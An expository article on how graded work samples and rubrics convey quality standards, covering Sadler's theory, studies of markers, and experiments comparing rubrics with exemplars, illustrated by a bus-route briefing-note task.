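# Using graded work samples to show what good work looks like, for students and for AI agents

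## What exemplars are and what they are meant to teach

An exemplar is a sample of work chosen to illustrate a stated level of quality. A teacher setting an essay may hand out a few of last year's essays with their grades, for the class to read before or during the writing. Exemplars suit work that can be better or worse without being simply right or wrong, such as essays, designs, laboratory reports and clinical interviews. A newcomer to this kind of work may study the instructions closely and still have little idea what good work looks like.

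Some fields avoid this difficulty without special effort. In *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems* (1989), Royce Sadler, an Australian researcher on assessment, observed that students in the manual, visual and performing arts routinely see one another's work and the teacher's judgment of it, because they work in open studios and workshops. Students in the humanities often write alone and never read what their classmates handed in. Graded samples let them see some of what arts students see in the studio, and Sadler supplied much of the theory behind using them.

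The same need arises when people delegate work to AI systems. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, and an AI judge is one that scores or ranks work. A prompt is the text that gives a model its instructions, and it can include samples of finished work.

### A briefing note about a bus route

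Suppose that each student in a public administration course writes a two-page briefing note advising a city whether to replace a bus route. Route 27 carries 1,200 passengers a day between the railway station and the hospital, a third fewer than four years ago, and the city could replace it with minibuses that passengers book by telephone or app. Every student receives the same file, which contains passenger counts, a passenger survey, and the results of a minibus trial in the next town. The teacher marks each note out of 30. A note could be equally good whether it advises replacing the route or keeping it.

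A criterion is a property used to judge work. A standard is the level of quality required, on one criterion or overall. People often use the two words interchangeably. Sadler explained the difference using a bicycle helmet in a January 1986 discussion paper for Queensland's schools, part of the Board of Secondary School Studies' *Review of school-based assessment (ROSBA)*. If the authorities require an impact resistance of at least 75 units for an A-grade helmet, impact resistance is the criterion and 75 units is the standard. A B-grade helmet has to meet a lower standard on the same criterion.

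For the briefing note, let the teacher use five criteria worth 6 marks each: the note answers the city's question, uses the file accurately, weighs the evidence against its own recommendation, follows an order that a busy reader can take in, and keeps its language plain. A rubric is a table that sets criteria like these against levels of performance. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, distinguished two ways of filling its cells. Some rubrics use words of quantity, from "little evident" up to "an extremely high level"; others describe the typical features of work at each level. Here is the line for the third criterion, written with typical features:

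| Criterion | Strong (5–6 marks) | Middling (3–4 marks) | Weak (0–2 marks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs the evidence against its own recommendation | Identifies the most serious evidence against the recommendation, judges how much it matters, and changes or defends the advice accordingly | Mentions evidence against the recommendation without judging how much it matters | Leaves out the evidence against the recommendation, or dismisses it without a reason |

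And here are three short passages that the teacher might place at those levels. The strong one earns 6 marks:

> We recommend replacing Route 27 with bookable minibuses, which would save about £310,000 a year. The best evidence against this is in the passenger survey. About 200 of the 1,200 daily passengers are hospital staff on early shifts, and in the trial one early minibus in four came late. We would therefore keep the two earliest buses, which would reduce the saving by £40,000. The survey also found that older passengers dislike booking. We give this less weight because most of them used the telephone line offered in the trial.

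The middling one earns 3:

> We recommend replacing Route 27 with bookable minibuses, which would save about £310,000 a year. There are some concerns. Hospital staff on early shifts may find the minibuses less reliable, and some older passengers dislike booking. The city should monitor these issues. On balance, however, the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

The weak one earns 1:

> The city should replace Route 27 with bookable minibuses. Passenger numbers have fallen by a third in four years, and the change would save about £310,000 a year. The trial in the next town went well. Some people always object to change, but the city cannot keep paying for a bus that fewer and fewer people use.

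The strong and middling passages raise the same two objections. In the strong passage, one objection costs £40,000 and changes the advice, while the other gets less weight for a stated reason. The middling passage's conclusion could stand unchanged if the objections were deleted. Weighing objections is a matter of degree, so it is what Sadler called a fuzzy criterion, one that shades from one state into another and has no exact meaning outside its context.

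The passages are exemplars for a single criterion. An exemplar for the whole task would be a complete two-page note with its mark, say 27, 17 or 8 out of 30. Definitions of an exemplar differ, and *Are Assessment Exemplars Useful?* (Grainger et al., 2018) quotes several. Sadler's, from 1987, requires that the examples be "typical of designated levels of quality or competence". Carless and Chan specify carefully chosen samples of student work, which would exclude anything the teacher wrote. Newlyn refers to best or worst practice, which would hardly include the middling passage. Sadler's definition is the widest of these and includes all three passages.

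A model answer is a single ideal response, offered as the thing to match. *Exemplars*, guidance for lecturers at Sheffield Hallam University by Kay, Heron and Tipi, makes much the same distinction, describing a model answer as a "perfect" answer and exemplars as work of varying standards. The same note can be either. If the teacher hands out the 27-mark note alone, as the way to do the task, students have a model answer, and they could easily conclude that a good note recommends minibuses. If the teacher hands it out with its mark, beside a 17-mark note and another 27-mark note that argues for keeping the bus, students have to work out what the two good notes share.

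### Four ways to fix a standard

Sadler wrote about exemplars with a whole school system in mind. Queensland had abolished its external examinations in 1970 and left grading to the schools, which ranked pupils against one another. From 1980 the state tried to move to grading against stated standards, which had to mean the same thing in every school. According to the Kyoto researcher Ishida, 石田 (2021), in *スタンダード準拠評価論の成立と新たな展開*, Sadler directed the unit that had to give the reform a workable theory, and wrote ten of its 21 discussion papers. In 1987 he described four ways to set a standard and make it known: numerical cut-offs, tacit knowledge, exemplars and verbal descriptions.

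A numerical cut-off is a threshold on a scale, such as 21 marks out of 30 for a merit. It is easy to announce, but it doesn't show a student what a 21-mark note contains. The number also has no fixed meaning. Sadler, writing for the Board of Secondary School Studies, noted that a student who scores 73% may have had an exceptionally easy test or a generous teacher, and that in some subjects 73% would be a fail.

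Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. An experienced teacher may recognise a merit note but struggle to explain why it is one. Sadler gave two reasons against leaving the standard in teachers' heads. First, teachers commonly refresh their sense of quality by looking through the pile of work before they grade it, so what counts as excellent depends on the work in that pile. Second, students have no access to the standard, so they keep depending on the teacher to find out how good their work is.

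Exemplars let a student see the standard. Their weakness is that one sample has many properties unrelated to its mark, and samples with the same mark may differ a good deal. Sadler argued that the number of samples needed to convey a standard by samples alone depends on the number of criteria, because more criteria mean more ways to produce work of a given quality. For example, if the briefing note is scored in whole numbers from 0 to 6 on each of its five criteria, there are 640 ways to get 21 marks out of 30. With only two such criteria, there are five ways to get 8 marks out of 12.

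Verbal descriptions, like the cells of the rubric, list the characteristic properties of work at a level. They are short and easy to copy between schools. But a reader cannot tell from the phrase "judges how much it matters" how much judging is enough.

Sadler favoured using exemplars and verbal descriptions together. As 石田 reconstructs the argument from Sadler's 1985 doctoral thesis, attaching a description to the samples reduces the number needed, and the samples provide the concrete examples without which nobody can interpret the description's abstract words. On the bus task, the rubric cell directs the student's attention to the weighing and away from the minibuses, and the strong passage shows what "judges" means.

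Sadler was never wholly confident in pairing written descriptions with samples. In 1982, before he took the Queensland post, he had predicted that the reform would probably fail because fuzzy criteria make it impossible to define a standard in words. He later abandoned this approach. He came to think that a description covers the general features of a level, so it fits no particular sample exactly and may omit what earned that sample its grade. His replacement still combined samples with words, but the samples now defined the standard, and each had its own written explanation of why it deserved its grade. He continued to hold that a standard needs some outward form.

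### What a learner needs in order to improve

In his 1989 article, Sadler tried to explain why students often improve little or not at all even when teachers give them regular and accurate judgements of their work. He traced this to the way courses leave the judging to the teacher. In his account, a learner needs to have a concept of the standard they are aiming for, compare their own performance with it, and act to close some of the gap.

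If the student who wrote the middling passage gets the whole note back with 17 out of 30, the mark shows that there is a gap but not what a better note would contain, so the student lacks a concept of the standard. The student also cannot compare the passage with a better one and notice that the objections in their own make no difference to its advice. Even a student who noticed this would still need a way to fix it, such as asking what it would take to meet each objection. Sadler counted information about a gap as feedback only when somebody uses it to alter the gap. By that definition the 17 is not feedback. He called such information "dangling data".

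Sadler held that a student must meet all three conditions at once. A teacher grading a finished note needs only a concept of the standard and the ability to compare the note with it. A writer has to keep the standard in mind, check the paragraph against it and revise, all while writing. Sadler quoted the eighteenth-century poet Shenstone, who wrote that every good poet includes a critic, though not every critic includes a poet. He added that a teacher's standard becomes a goal only when the student wants to reach it, and that a student who finds the gap too wide may give up. He therefore thought that a class may need access to a range of standards, not only the highest, and a single model answer cannot supply that range.

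This theory rests on argument and on what teachers commonly observe. He limited it to work that people judge on several criteria at once, and thought it less relevant where answers are either correct or incorrect.

### The two jobs of an exemplar

Exemplars can help students meet two of Sadler's conditions. They can convey the standard by giving students a concrete idea of what a teacher means by a strong note. They can also give students practice in comparing, because deciding which of several notes is better, and by how much, is what a writer must do with a draft.

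Exemplars are meant to build evaluative judgement, which *Developing evaluative judgement* (*Higher Education*, 2018) defines as the capability to make decisions about the quality of one's own work and that of others. The article proposes that universities treat it as a goal in its own right, since graduates will need it when no teacher is there to mark their work. *Why Lecturers use Exemplars and how they use them*, a New Zealand research report, draws on earlier studies to credit exemplars with a key role in developing this ability.

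The two jobs make different demands on the teacher. Posting three graded notes on a course page may convey some of the standard, but it gives students no practice in judging, because the grades are already there. To get that practice, students have to judge the work themselves and then compare their verdict with the teacher's. Carless, in *Dialogic use of exemplars*, therefore emphasizes discussion, in which students share differing opinions of a sample and explain their reasons. He warns that students may otherwise treat the sample as a model to imitate.

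Neither job covers Sadler's remaining condition, acting to close the gap. Sadler noted that reading other people's work does give students more techniques to use, and a reader might adapt the idea of keeping the two earliest buses. But he insisted that recognising quality and producing it are separate abilities. Art critics can judge paintings expertly and be unable to paint. Similarly, a student might easily rank the three bus passages and still fail to find the one figure in an unfamiliar survey that counts against the recommendation.

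A study can therefore find that exemplars improved students' judging but find no improvement in their writing, or the reverse, so it matters which one the researchers measured. Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. Cohen's d and Hedges' g are two versions of this calculation. If marks on the briefing note had a standard deviation of 5, and students who had studied exemplars averaged 19 while the others averaged 17, the effect size would be 0.4.

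## When written criteria are not enough

A teacher can specify some tasks completely in words, though a briefing note is harder to specify. Suppose that, instead of a briefing note, the city wanted a computer program to assign passengers to minibuses. Anyone could judge the program by counting how many bookings it handles correctly, timing it, and running it on awkward cases, such as forty people who all want to reach the hospital by seven. Sadler exempted tasks like this from his 2009 criticism of preset criteria because these measurements cover everything that quality means for them. A student could learn the standard without an exemplar.

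### Sharp and fuzzy criteria

In his 1989 article, Sadler contrasted fuzzy criteria with sharp ones. A sharp criterion changes abruptly from one state to another, such as from correct to incorrect. The note either fits on two pages or it doesn't, and it either gives the daily passenger count as 1,200 or gets it wrong. How well the note weighs the evidence and how plain its language is are fuzzy criteria, because they vary by degree.

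Sadler called a judgement qualitative when a person makes it directly and no formula would let a non-expert make it instead. He gave such judgements five characteristics, though a particular judgement may lack some of them. All five turn up when the teacher marks the bus notes:

- The criteria interlock. A student who adds the cost of keeping the early buses weighs the evidence better, but may bury the recommendation under figures.
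- At least some of the criteria are fuzzy, as plain language is here.
- The judge chooses criteria to suit the work. Sadler collected about 50 that published sources had applied to writing, from accuracy to flair, and a marker uses only a few at a time. A good judge also knows when to suspend a rule, for example by accepting a technical term because the city's lawyers need it.
- Nobody can confirm the verdict by an independent method. If one teacher gives a note 17 and another gives it 21, they can ask a third teacher, but that only adds another judgement of the same kind.
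- The mark comes after the judgement. The teacher decides that the note is middling and then picks a number to express this.

A rubric with marks in its cells reverses that order. The teacher scores each criterion, and the sum becomes the verdict.

### When the total is wrong

Analytic grading builds a grade from separate scores, while in holistic grading the teacher judges the whole piece of work and then gives reasons. Sadler argued in 2009 that analytic grading is indeterminate, meaning that the criteria and the rule for combining them cannot produce the right grade for every piece of work. He distinguished this from vagueness, which a teacher can fix by adding information.

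Suppose a student opens a note by recommending minibuses and promising a saving of £310,000. In the fourth paragraph, the student weighs the objections well and decides to keep the two earliest buses, which cuts the saving to £270,000, but never goes back to change the opening. A teacher who takes the criteria one at a time could fairly give 5 marks for each, which makes 25 out of 30. But a councillor who reads only the opening will vote for a saving that the city won't get, and the teacher may well think the note is worth 17.

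Written criteria can also score good work too low. Another student notices in the passenger counts that almost the whole fall comes from one stop, and in the survey that the hospital has moved its entrance ten minutes' walk away from it. This student advises the city to move the stop and count again before replacing anything. The note scores 2 for answering the city's question, because it recommends neither option, 5 for accuracy, 3 for weighing the evidence, 4 for order and 5 for language, which makes 19. It may be the most useful note in the class because the student found the cause of the problem, but no criterion on the list covers this.

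Sadler reported that teachers who notice a gap between the total score and their overall verdict commonly adjust the separate scores until the two agree. The student then gets a completed rubric that appears to explain the grade but doesn't. The teacher could openly credit the hospital discovery, but Sadler regarded a published list of criteria as an implicit contract with students, which an extra criterion would breach.

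Teachers can fix the part of this trouble that comes from adding the scores, which lets strong scores make up for weak ones. An elegant essay on bus policy in general could collect 6 marks for order and 6 for language without mentioning what to do about Route 27. Sadler described an alternative, the conjunctive rule, under which work must reach a minimum on every criterion to earn a given grade. That rule would catch the elegant essay, but it wouldn't help the student who found the hospital entrance, and it might fail them outright for the 2.

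Sadler drew these cases from conversations with academics, many of whom recognised them, but he did not report how often they happen. A teacher could accept his argument and still use a rubric for ordinary notes. He also assumed that a piece of work has a true grade that both methods approximate, and admitted that this begged the question. If a teacher's overall impression is mostly habit, a rubric total that disagrees with it may be the better grade. He answered that a holistic judgment can include features the rubric leaves out, so it gives a fuller, and to that extent truer, picture of the work.

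### Why longer descriptions do not help

Sadler argued in 2014 that no wording of criteria, however careful, could fully specify an academic standard. He compared descriptions of academic standards with the Australian and New Zealand standard for safety goggles. To test goggles for medium impact resistance, a technician puts them on a dummy head and fires a 6 mm steel ball at them at 45 metres a second. The goggles fail if a lens cracks through into pieces, if more than 5 mg of material comes off its far side, if the ball passes through, or if anything touches an eye of the dummy head. Any competent person with the equipment should get the same result, because the units of measurement are the same everywhere.

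The word "thorough" doesn't set a fixed standard. Suppose the rubric requires a strong note to weigh the evidence thoroughly. The teacher can decide how much weighing that takes only by thinking of other notes. In a first-year class, two objections, one with a cost attached, may be enough, but the city's transport director might call the same note hasty. Sadler thought one rubric can seem to fit first-year and postgraduate work equally well because teachers stretch its words to cover whatever they are marking.

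If a criterion replaces "thoroughly" with "considers all the major objections", the teacher still has to decide which objections are major. The teacher could instead require at least two objections with a figure for each, which anyone could check. But a student could meet that requirement by giving figures for two trivial objections, while a student who found the one decisive objection would fail, so the criterion would no longer describe weighing objections well.

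Hussey and Smith, cited in *Conceptual acrobatics* (Hudson, Bloxham and colleagues, 2017), argue that phrases such as "critically analyse" seem precise only to readers who already understand what the task requires, so they are least useful to the students who most need an explanation.

### Knowledge that people cannot write down

Experienced teachers fill the gaps in a rubric with tacit knowledge, an idea Sadler traced to the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In Sadler's account, people acquire this knowledge only through experience and pass it on by sharing experiences with others in an atmosphere of trust.

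Hudson and colleagues describe a dispute over whether tacit knowledge is merely unwritten or could never be written. Nonaka and Takeuchi's 1995 theory treated it as something people can convert into explicit statements. Tsoukas, following Polanyi, held that some of it can never be converted. He gave the example of a map, which someone with the skill to read it has to relate to the ground, however detailed it is.

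If conversion works, it makes sense for teachers to keep improving the rubric, but if Tsoukas is right, students will need practice on real notes however good the rubric becomes. Sadler's argument about elastic words supports Tsoukas where the criteria are fuzzy. Still, teachers may know a good deal that they could put into words but haven't. For example, a teacher who always marks down notes that leave the recommendation until the end can tell the class so in one sentence.

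### What markers do with written criteria

In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked twelve lecturers from two universities to think aloud while grading two written assignments. The lecturers judged the work as a whole. Many did not use the written criteria, and those who did mostly turned to them afterwards, to refine, check or justify a decision.

A later project involved 24 external examiners, experienced academics who review the standards of courses at other British universities. They came from chemistry, history, psychology and nursing, and the six in each subject assessed the same five pieces of student work. Liao reports in *The complexity of grading student work* (2023) that all six examiners in a subject gave the same rank to only one of the 20 pieces. Bloxham and her colleagues concluded in *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking* (2016) that such variation is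 inevitable and universities should be honest with students about it.

In interviews, the examiners spoke more respectfully of written criteria. Hudson and colleagues found that the view they asserted most confidently was that an examiner should mark by whatever criteria the local students had received, though several then retreated from it. One hoped she would rigorously apply even appalling criteria, because that would be fair, and soon after compared this attitude to a Nazi officer saying he was only doing his job. Another called the criteria almost a contract with students, but expected that at some point she would go with her instincts.

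Liao interviewed seven teachers who shared a rubric on a general education programme in Hong Kong. The teachers found phrases such as "relevant evidence" too general, but only one showed notes spelling out what the abstract wording meant. Another considered curiosity essential in a student and read it into the criteria. Markers also rely on comparing pieces of work. In *Investigating assessment judgement in higher education*, Bloxham quotes a marker who gave two pieces 62 and 58, looked at them together, and considered widening the gap to 63 or 64 and 56.

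These are small studies that describe how markers reach a grade. They don't show that written criteria make grades worse. A marker who never consults the criteria may have absorbed them. Bloxham's *You can see the quality in front of your eyes* quotes a history lecturer who no longer referred to the written descriptions because they had become part of the lecturer's experience. If most markers go by overall impression, their disagreement is at least as much evidence against overall impressions as against written criteria.

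### The case for writing criteria down

Sadler gave a fair account of the reasons others offer for explicit criteria. Students who know the criteria beforehand can shape their work to fit the task, and their grades need not depend on how well their classmates did. Teachers judge everyone's work against the same template, students can see how the teacher reached the grade, and feedback is quicker to write. The next section covers measurements of whether rubrics also raise students' marks.

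Written criteria also help a student question a mark. A student who scored 3 for weighing the evidence can point to the criteria for 5 marks and ask what was missing, whereas a student who has only an overall 17 can do little more than ask the teacher to look again.

An unwritten standard can hide prejudice as well as expertise. Sadler reviewed research going back to the 1920s on what distorts holistic marking. A marker may score a middling essay too low after reading several excellent ones. A marker may also reward a student for being cooperative, let race or gender affect the mark, or grow more lenient while working through the pile. Sadler doubted that marking criterion by criterion would avoid all of this, since each separate score is also a small judgement. But if every teacher records separate scores, a colleague can at least look for a pattern in them.

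Unwritten standards also hide disagreement. Two teachers may both give a note 17, one marking it down for thin weighing and the other for clumsy language. Sadler observed that markers often agree on a grade but differ substantially on the criteria behind it. If neither teacher writes down a reason, they won't discover that they disagree, and the student may spend weeks fixing the wrong fault.

Adding more judges does not necessarily make marking more reliable. *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024), an essay from SEDA, a British association for staff who develop university teaching, describes how a president of the British Psychological Society studied marking on his own degree programme. The essay reports that the marking was unreliable even though staff had specified the assignments and criteria. Second markers made it worse, and external markers much worse,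 because they brought different standards.

Newcomers probably gain the most from written criteria. In Liao's study, both novice teachers preferred to mark criterion by criterion, while three of the five experienced teachers preferred an overall judgement. One novice wanted training because they could not clearly tell an A- from a B+. The sample was only seven teachers, but it would make sense for people to need the criteria most before they have the knowledge that lets others ignore them. Bloxham thought criteria were also useful as statements that staff can discuss and check their overall verdicts against. She thought that if a university simply reassured students that its lecturers know their subjects, that would not withstand scrutiny.

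### Whether samples escape the objection

Sadler's objection to "thorough", that a reader has to interpret it, also applies to exemplars. Nothing in the strong passage about Route 27 indicates that a reader should learn from how it weighs objections rather than from its support for minibuses.

Students also have to interpret graded samples, but this is easier than interpreting written criteria. Sadler drew on psychological research going back to Thurstone in the 1920s, which found that people are poor at holding an absolute level of quality in their heads but fairly consistent at comparing two things. A student who reads "thorough" has to imagine the level it describes, while a student who has a strong passage can compare it with their own paragraph and ask which responds more fully to objections.

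A sample can also fix the meaning of the words in written criteria when it comes with an explanation, as in Sadler's 2014 scheme. If the explanation describes the weighing in the 6-mark passage as thorough, the student can see that "thorough" refers to the £40,000 deducted for the early buses. Sadler found a precedent in biology, where taxonomists had struggled to define groups of organisms by their common features and came to rely instead on chosen specimens with detailed descriptions.

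He wrote this scheme for competent assessors. Students are not yet competent and may compare the wrong thing, such as whether their note recommends minibuses. Markers also have to agree that the passage deserves its 6, which a later section covers. Samples can also narrow what people accept as good, and Sadler warned that exemplars make a written description more constraining. If three samples all advise either replacing the bus or keeping it, the note about the hospital entrance could easily look like a mistake.

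### What to write as a check and what to show

A workable rule is to write a check for anything that two competent people who had never discussed the task would settle in the same way, without looking at other students' work. Sadler's own examples of such criteria were length and referencing style. Everything else should have a name, so that newcomers know where to look, and samples that show what the name means. Many fuzzy criteria have some part that the teacher can write as a check:

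| Part of the briefing note | Write as a check | Show in samples |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No more than two pages | Nothing |
| Use of the file | Every figure matches the file | Which figures deserve space |
| Answer | States what the city should do next about Route 27 | Good notes that give different answers, including one that questions the choice |
| Weighing the evidence | Includes some evidence against the recommendation | How much that evidence should change the advice |
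| Order | Puts the recommendation in the first paragraph | How the rest leads a busy reader through the reasons |
| Language | Spells out every abbreviation | How plain is plain enough |

The checks should act as minimum requirements. If they earn marks, students can collect a respectable total from them without weighing anything.

Sadler proposed a test for any set of criteria, which a teacher can use to find out whether a list of checks is enough by itself. The teacher tries to think of an outstanding piece of work that does badly on some of the checks, and a poor piece that does well on all of them. Both are hard to invent for the program that assigns passengers to minibuses, but the teacher has probably marked briefing notes of both kinds.

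## Choosing between a rubric, exemplars and both

A teacher who has a rubric for the Route 27 note and a few graded notes has to decide whether to give the class the rubric, the notes or both. In the two experiments described below that compared a rubric alone with a rubric plus samples, the students who had only the rubric scored higher, even though samples show what the words in the rubric mean.

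### Revising a research proposal

In *Mind the gap!* (2013), Lipnevich, McCallen and colleagues looked for a way to help college students improve their drafts without a teacher commenting on each one. They worked with 100 second-year students in child development courses at three campuses of an American university. Each student wrote a two- to three-page proposal for a study of children, on a topic of their choice. The assignment sheet named the criteria but did not describe levels of performance.

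Once the first drafts were in, the instructors used a random draw to decide which students to email a rubric (36 students), three sample proposals (32) or both (32). None of the students received comments or a score. They had five days to revise, and two of the researchers marked both drafts out of 30, using the rubric.

The rubric had ten criteria, each worth 1, 2 or 3 points. For the full 3 points on participants, for example, a student had to state who would take part and how many, with their gender, age, ethnicity and social background. In the sample labelled strong, the writer proposes to study 50 seven-year-olds, half of them girls, from various ethnic and economic backgrounds. The average sample gives only the number of children, their age and that they have special needs. In the weak one, the writer says they might ask ten children. Each sample's label gave its score or range of scores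 but no explanation. A student with the rubric could read what a proposal should include, while a student with the samples had to compare them and notice that the details about participants mattered.

| Material | Students | First draft | Second draft | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | 36 | 18.9 | 24.6 | 1.54 |
| Three exemplars | 32 | 19.0 | 22.9 | 1.04 |
| Both | 32 | 18.7 | 22.3 | 1.04 |

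All three groups improved a great deal. The effect sizes compare each group's second draft with its own first draft, so they include whatever students would have gained by revising without help. The differences between the groups were smaller. On the second draft, the rubric group scored 1.7 points more than the exemplar group (about 0.4 standard deviations) and 2.3 points more than the group given both (about 0.6). The researchers had expected the exemplars to work best.

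### What students did with the weaker samples

Afterwards the instructors asked the students how they had used the material. Everyone in the exemplar group said they had not used the weak or average proposal when revising. "Why waste time on weak ones?" asked one. Students who had both the rubric and the samples said they had at most glanced at the weaker proposals, and most found the excellent one more helpful than the rubric. One student said it had been "really easy" to make a proposal look like the one the instructor provided.

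Students in the rubric group described going through their drafts line by line. They liked the rubric but wished they had also had a sample. If a teacher asks students what they would like, they will therefore probably ask for samples, although the students who got samples in this experiment scored lower.

Students told all this to their own instructors, mostly in group discussions, where a confident speaker can sway the others. Even so, their agreement is striking, and it matters for Sadler's suggestion that a class may need to see a range of standards. The exemplar group had that range but used only the best work in it, so in effect they had a model answer.

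Lipnevich and colleagues explained the result by how closely the students examined their own work. A student with only a rubric must check whether each part of the draft meets the requirements, while a student with an excellent proposal can imitate it without checking whether they have understood the task. This explanation fits what the students said, but nobody watched them revise, so it remains a plausible guess.

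### Why the ranking is uncertain

The experiment had no control group that revised without any material, because the university's ethics board refused permission for one. The researchers pointed instead to an earlier experiment by Lipnevich and Smith, in which students who reworked an essay without feedback did not improve, while those with detailed feedback improved by more than a standard deviation. That result is somewhat reassuring, but the students writing proposals were marked on their revised work, so they had a reason to save effort for it, and some said they seldom spent enough time on writing and editing. Part of the gain in every group may come from having another five days.

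The missing control group makes only the size of the gains uncertain, but the marking affects which group came out ahead. The researchers scored the proposals with the same rubric they had given to the rubric group, so those students were working from the marking scheme. For 3 points on format, for instance, a student needed a cover page in the style of the American Psychological Association, with a running head. A student could add that in a minute and gain a point without proposing a better study.

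The researchers also wrote the three samples themselves, to fit the levels of the rubric. Samples from a past class might have contained good ideas that the rubric didn't cover, like the note about the hospital entrance, but the researchers' samples could only illustrate the rubric. The weak proposal didn't fit the rubric exactly, because it was labelled as scoring less than 10 points, which is impossible if each of the ten criteria earns at least 1.

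Lipnevich and colleagues replied to the objection about the shared rubric. The students who received both the rubric and the samples also had the marking scheme, so if it explained the result, they should have done as well as the rubric group. Instead, they did no better than the students who had only the samples. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive. Most of the students with both said they relied more on the excellent sample than on the rubric, so they could easily have lost the advantage of knowing the marking scheme. It would have helped to have some markers judge the proposals as wholes, without the rubric.

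The statistical evidence is also weaker than reported. The article gives a p-value below 0.01 for the overall difference between the groups. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the material made no difference. But the article's test result, F(2, 96) = 4.0, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02. The reported p-value is probably the mistake, because the F value agrees with the published share of variation that the material explains, 0.08. A p-value of 0.02 is still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

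The researchers then compared the groups in pairs, using a test that doesn't correct for the number of comparisons. A rough calculation from the published means gives a p-value close to 0.05 for the rubric against the exemplars, and below 0.01 for the rubric against the two combined. A strict correction for three comparisons would multiply these p-values by three. The rubric group would then still be ahead of the students who had both, but not clearly ahead of those who had only the exemplars.

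The evidence better supports the finding that adding these samples to this rubric did not help and probably hurt. The researchers did not test whether any of the students wrote a better proposal the next time.

### Two school experiments with a control group

Lipnevich worked with Panadero and Calistro on another comparison, *Unraveling the effects of rubrics and exemplars on student writing performance* (2023). It involved 206 high-school pupils and four conditions, including a control group. Pupils again wrote a draft before they saw the material, but this time their teachers demonstrated how to use rubrics and exemplars to assess and revise a piece of writing. The rubrics covered reading, writing and analysis, each with four levels of performance.

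*Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) lists six unlabelled effect sizes from this experiment, between 0.92 and 1.62. There would be six if pupils with only a rubric and pupils with a rubric and exemplars were each compared with the control group on the three outcomes. If that is where they come from, pupils with a rubric did much better than the control group in reading, writing and analysis, whether or not they also had exemplars. A rubric alone again did better than a rubric with exemplars, according to *How to support at-risk writers* (Peltzer, Lira Lorca and colleagues, 2025).

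Peltzer and colleagues suspected that the result might differ for pupils who struggle, especially in a foreign language. Their own experiment involved 202 pupils in Year 9, about 15 years old, who were learning English at German comprehensive schools in poorer areas. The researchers taught all of them to write argumentative essays, in four sessions totalling four and a half hours. Pupils wrote an essay on student exchanges, revised it in the next session, then wrote and revised another on a related topic. The researchers randomly assigned them to four conditions:

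- *Rubric and exemplar.* Each pupil received a sheet with twelve criteria, on which a researcher had ticked "yes", "partly" or "not yet" for that pupil's essay. With it came a short essay that met all twelve criteria, with abbreviations showing where it met each one. The pupils also did a class exercise in finding the criteria in a sample.
- *Comments.* Each pupil received comments in the margins of their essay, on the same twelve points.
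- *Rubric, exemplar and comments.* Pupils received all of this and could choose what to use.
- *Teaching only.* These pupils revised without written feedback and served as the control group.

In this experiment the exemplar was really a model answer. The researchers scored each essay out of 24 for structure and coherence, including whether it had a thesis statement, a counterargument with a reply, and a conclusion. They split the pupils into a weaker and a stronger half using an essay written before the teaching.

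| Material | Weaker writers: first essay | Weaker writers: last revision | Stronger writers: first essay | Stronger writers: last revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and exemplar | 6.3 | 15.0 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Comments | 6.6 | 10.6 | 9.5 | 14.4 |
| Rubric, exemplar and comments | 6.7 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 16.9 |
| Teaching only | 5.3 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 14.5 |

(The published table has the headings of the last two conditions swapped, to judge by the group sizes given elsewhere in the article.)

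Among the weaker writers, only those who had the rubric and exemplar without comments did clearly better than the control group, scoring an average of 2.6 points more across the four pieces of writing. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 5.2 points, so the true advantage could be large or almost nothing. Weaker writers who also received comments gained about as much as those who had only the teaching.

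In Peltzer and colleagues' study, the weaker writers, unlike the stronger ones, were helped by no feedback other than the rubric and exemplar. The paper concludes that this material particularly benefited weaker writers, but the scores don't clearly show that they benefited more than stronger writers. Stronger writers who received it gained 9.4 points, and weaker writers gained 8.7. At the last revision, the weaker writers led the control group by 5.1 points and the stronger writers by 3.7. However, the stronger writers gained 5.4 points more than the control group, while the weaker writers gained 4.1 more. The order changes because the groups did not start at the same level.

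The extra comments do not seem to have helped the stronger writers either. Those who received everything gained 7.7 points, compared with 9.4 for those who had only the rubric and exemplar and 4.0 for the control group. The researchers suggest, though they did not measure this, that struggling writers in a foreign language already have so much to think about that more advice overloads them, while a short list of criteria gives them a manageable order of work.

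The experiment also provides some evidence on whether the benefit lasts beyond one piece of work, which the experiment with undergraduates could not. Pupils wrote the essay on the new topic before getting any feedback on it. Among the weaker writers, those who had earlier had the rubric and exemplar scored 11.0, and the control group scored 7.6. Among the stronger writers, the scores were 14.4 and 11.5. Both essays called for the same structure, so pupils may have learned the twelve parts of an argumentative essay rather than how to argue.

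Again, the scores are based on the rubric's criteria. Here, though, the comments covered the same criteria, so the comparison between the kinds of feedback is fairer. The team also reported in an earlier article on the project that feedback with a rubric and exemplar improved the overall quality of pupils' writing, which is harder to achieve by ticking off the parts a rubric lists.

The experiment can't show whether the rubric, the exemplar or the ticks produced the effect, because pupils always received them together. The ticks gave pupils an outside opinion of their own drafts, which the American undergraduates never had. The exemplar also came with signposts to the rubric, and pupils practised matching the two. With the proposals, students received the samples and the rubric as separate documents and were left to connect them on their own, which most didn't try to do. This difference may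 explain why the combination worked in Germany, but nobody has tested it directly.

These studies share researchers. Lipnevich led both comparisons of a rubric alone with a rubric plus samples, and Panadero co-wrote the second comparison, the German experiment, and the two reviews of rubric research below. Replications by other teams would add more than further analysis of these studies.

### What the wider research on rubrics adds

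Far more researchers have compared a rubric with no rubric. Panadero, Jonsson and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Rubrics on Academic Performance, Self-Regulated Learning, and self-Efficacy*, pooled the results of studies with a control group in a meta-analysis, which calculates an average effect across studies:

| Outcome | Studies | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, compared with a control group | 21 | 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.83 |
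| Improvement in performance, compared with a control group | 12 | 0.38 | 0.02 to 0.75 |
| Self-regulated learning, such as planning and checking one's work | 5 | 0.23 | −0.15 to 0.60 |
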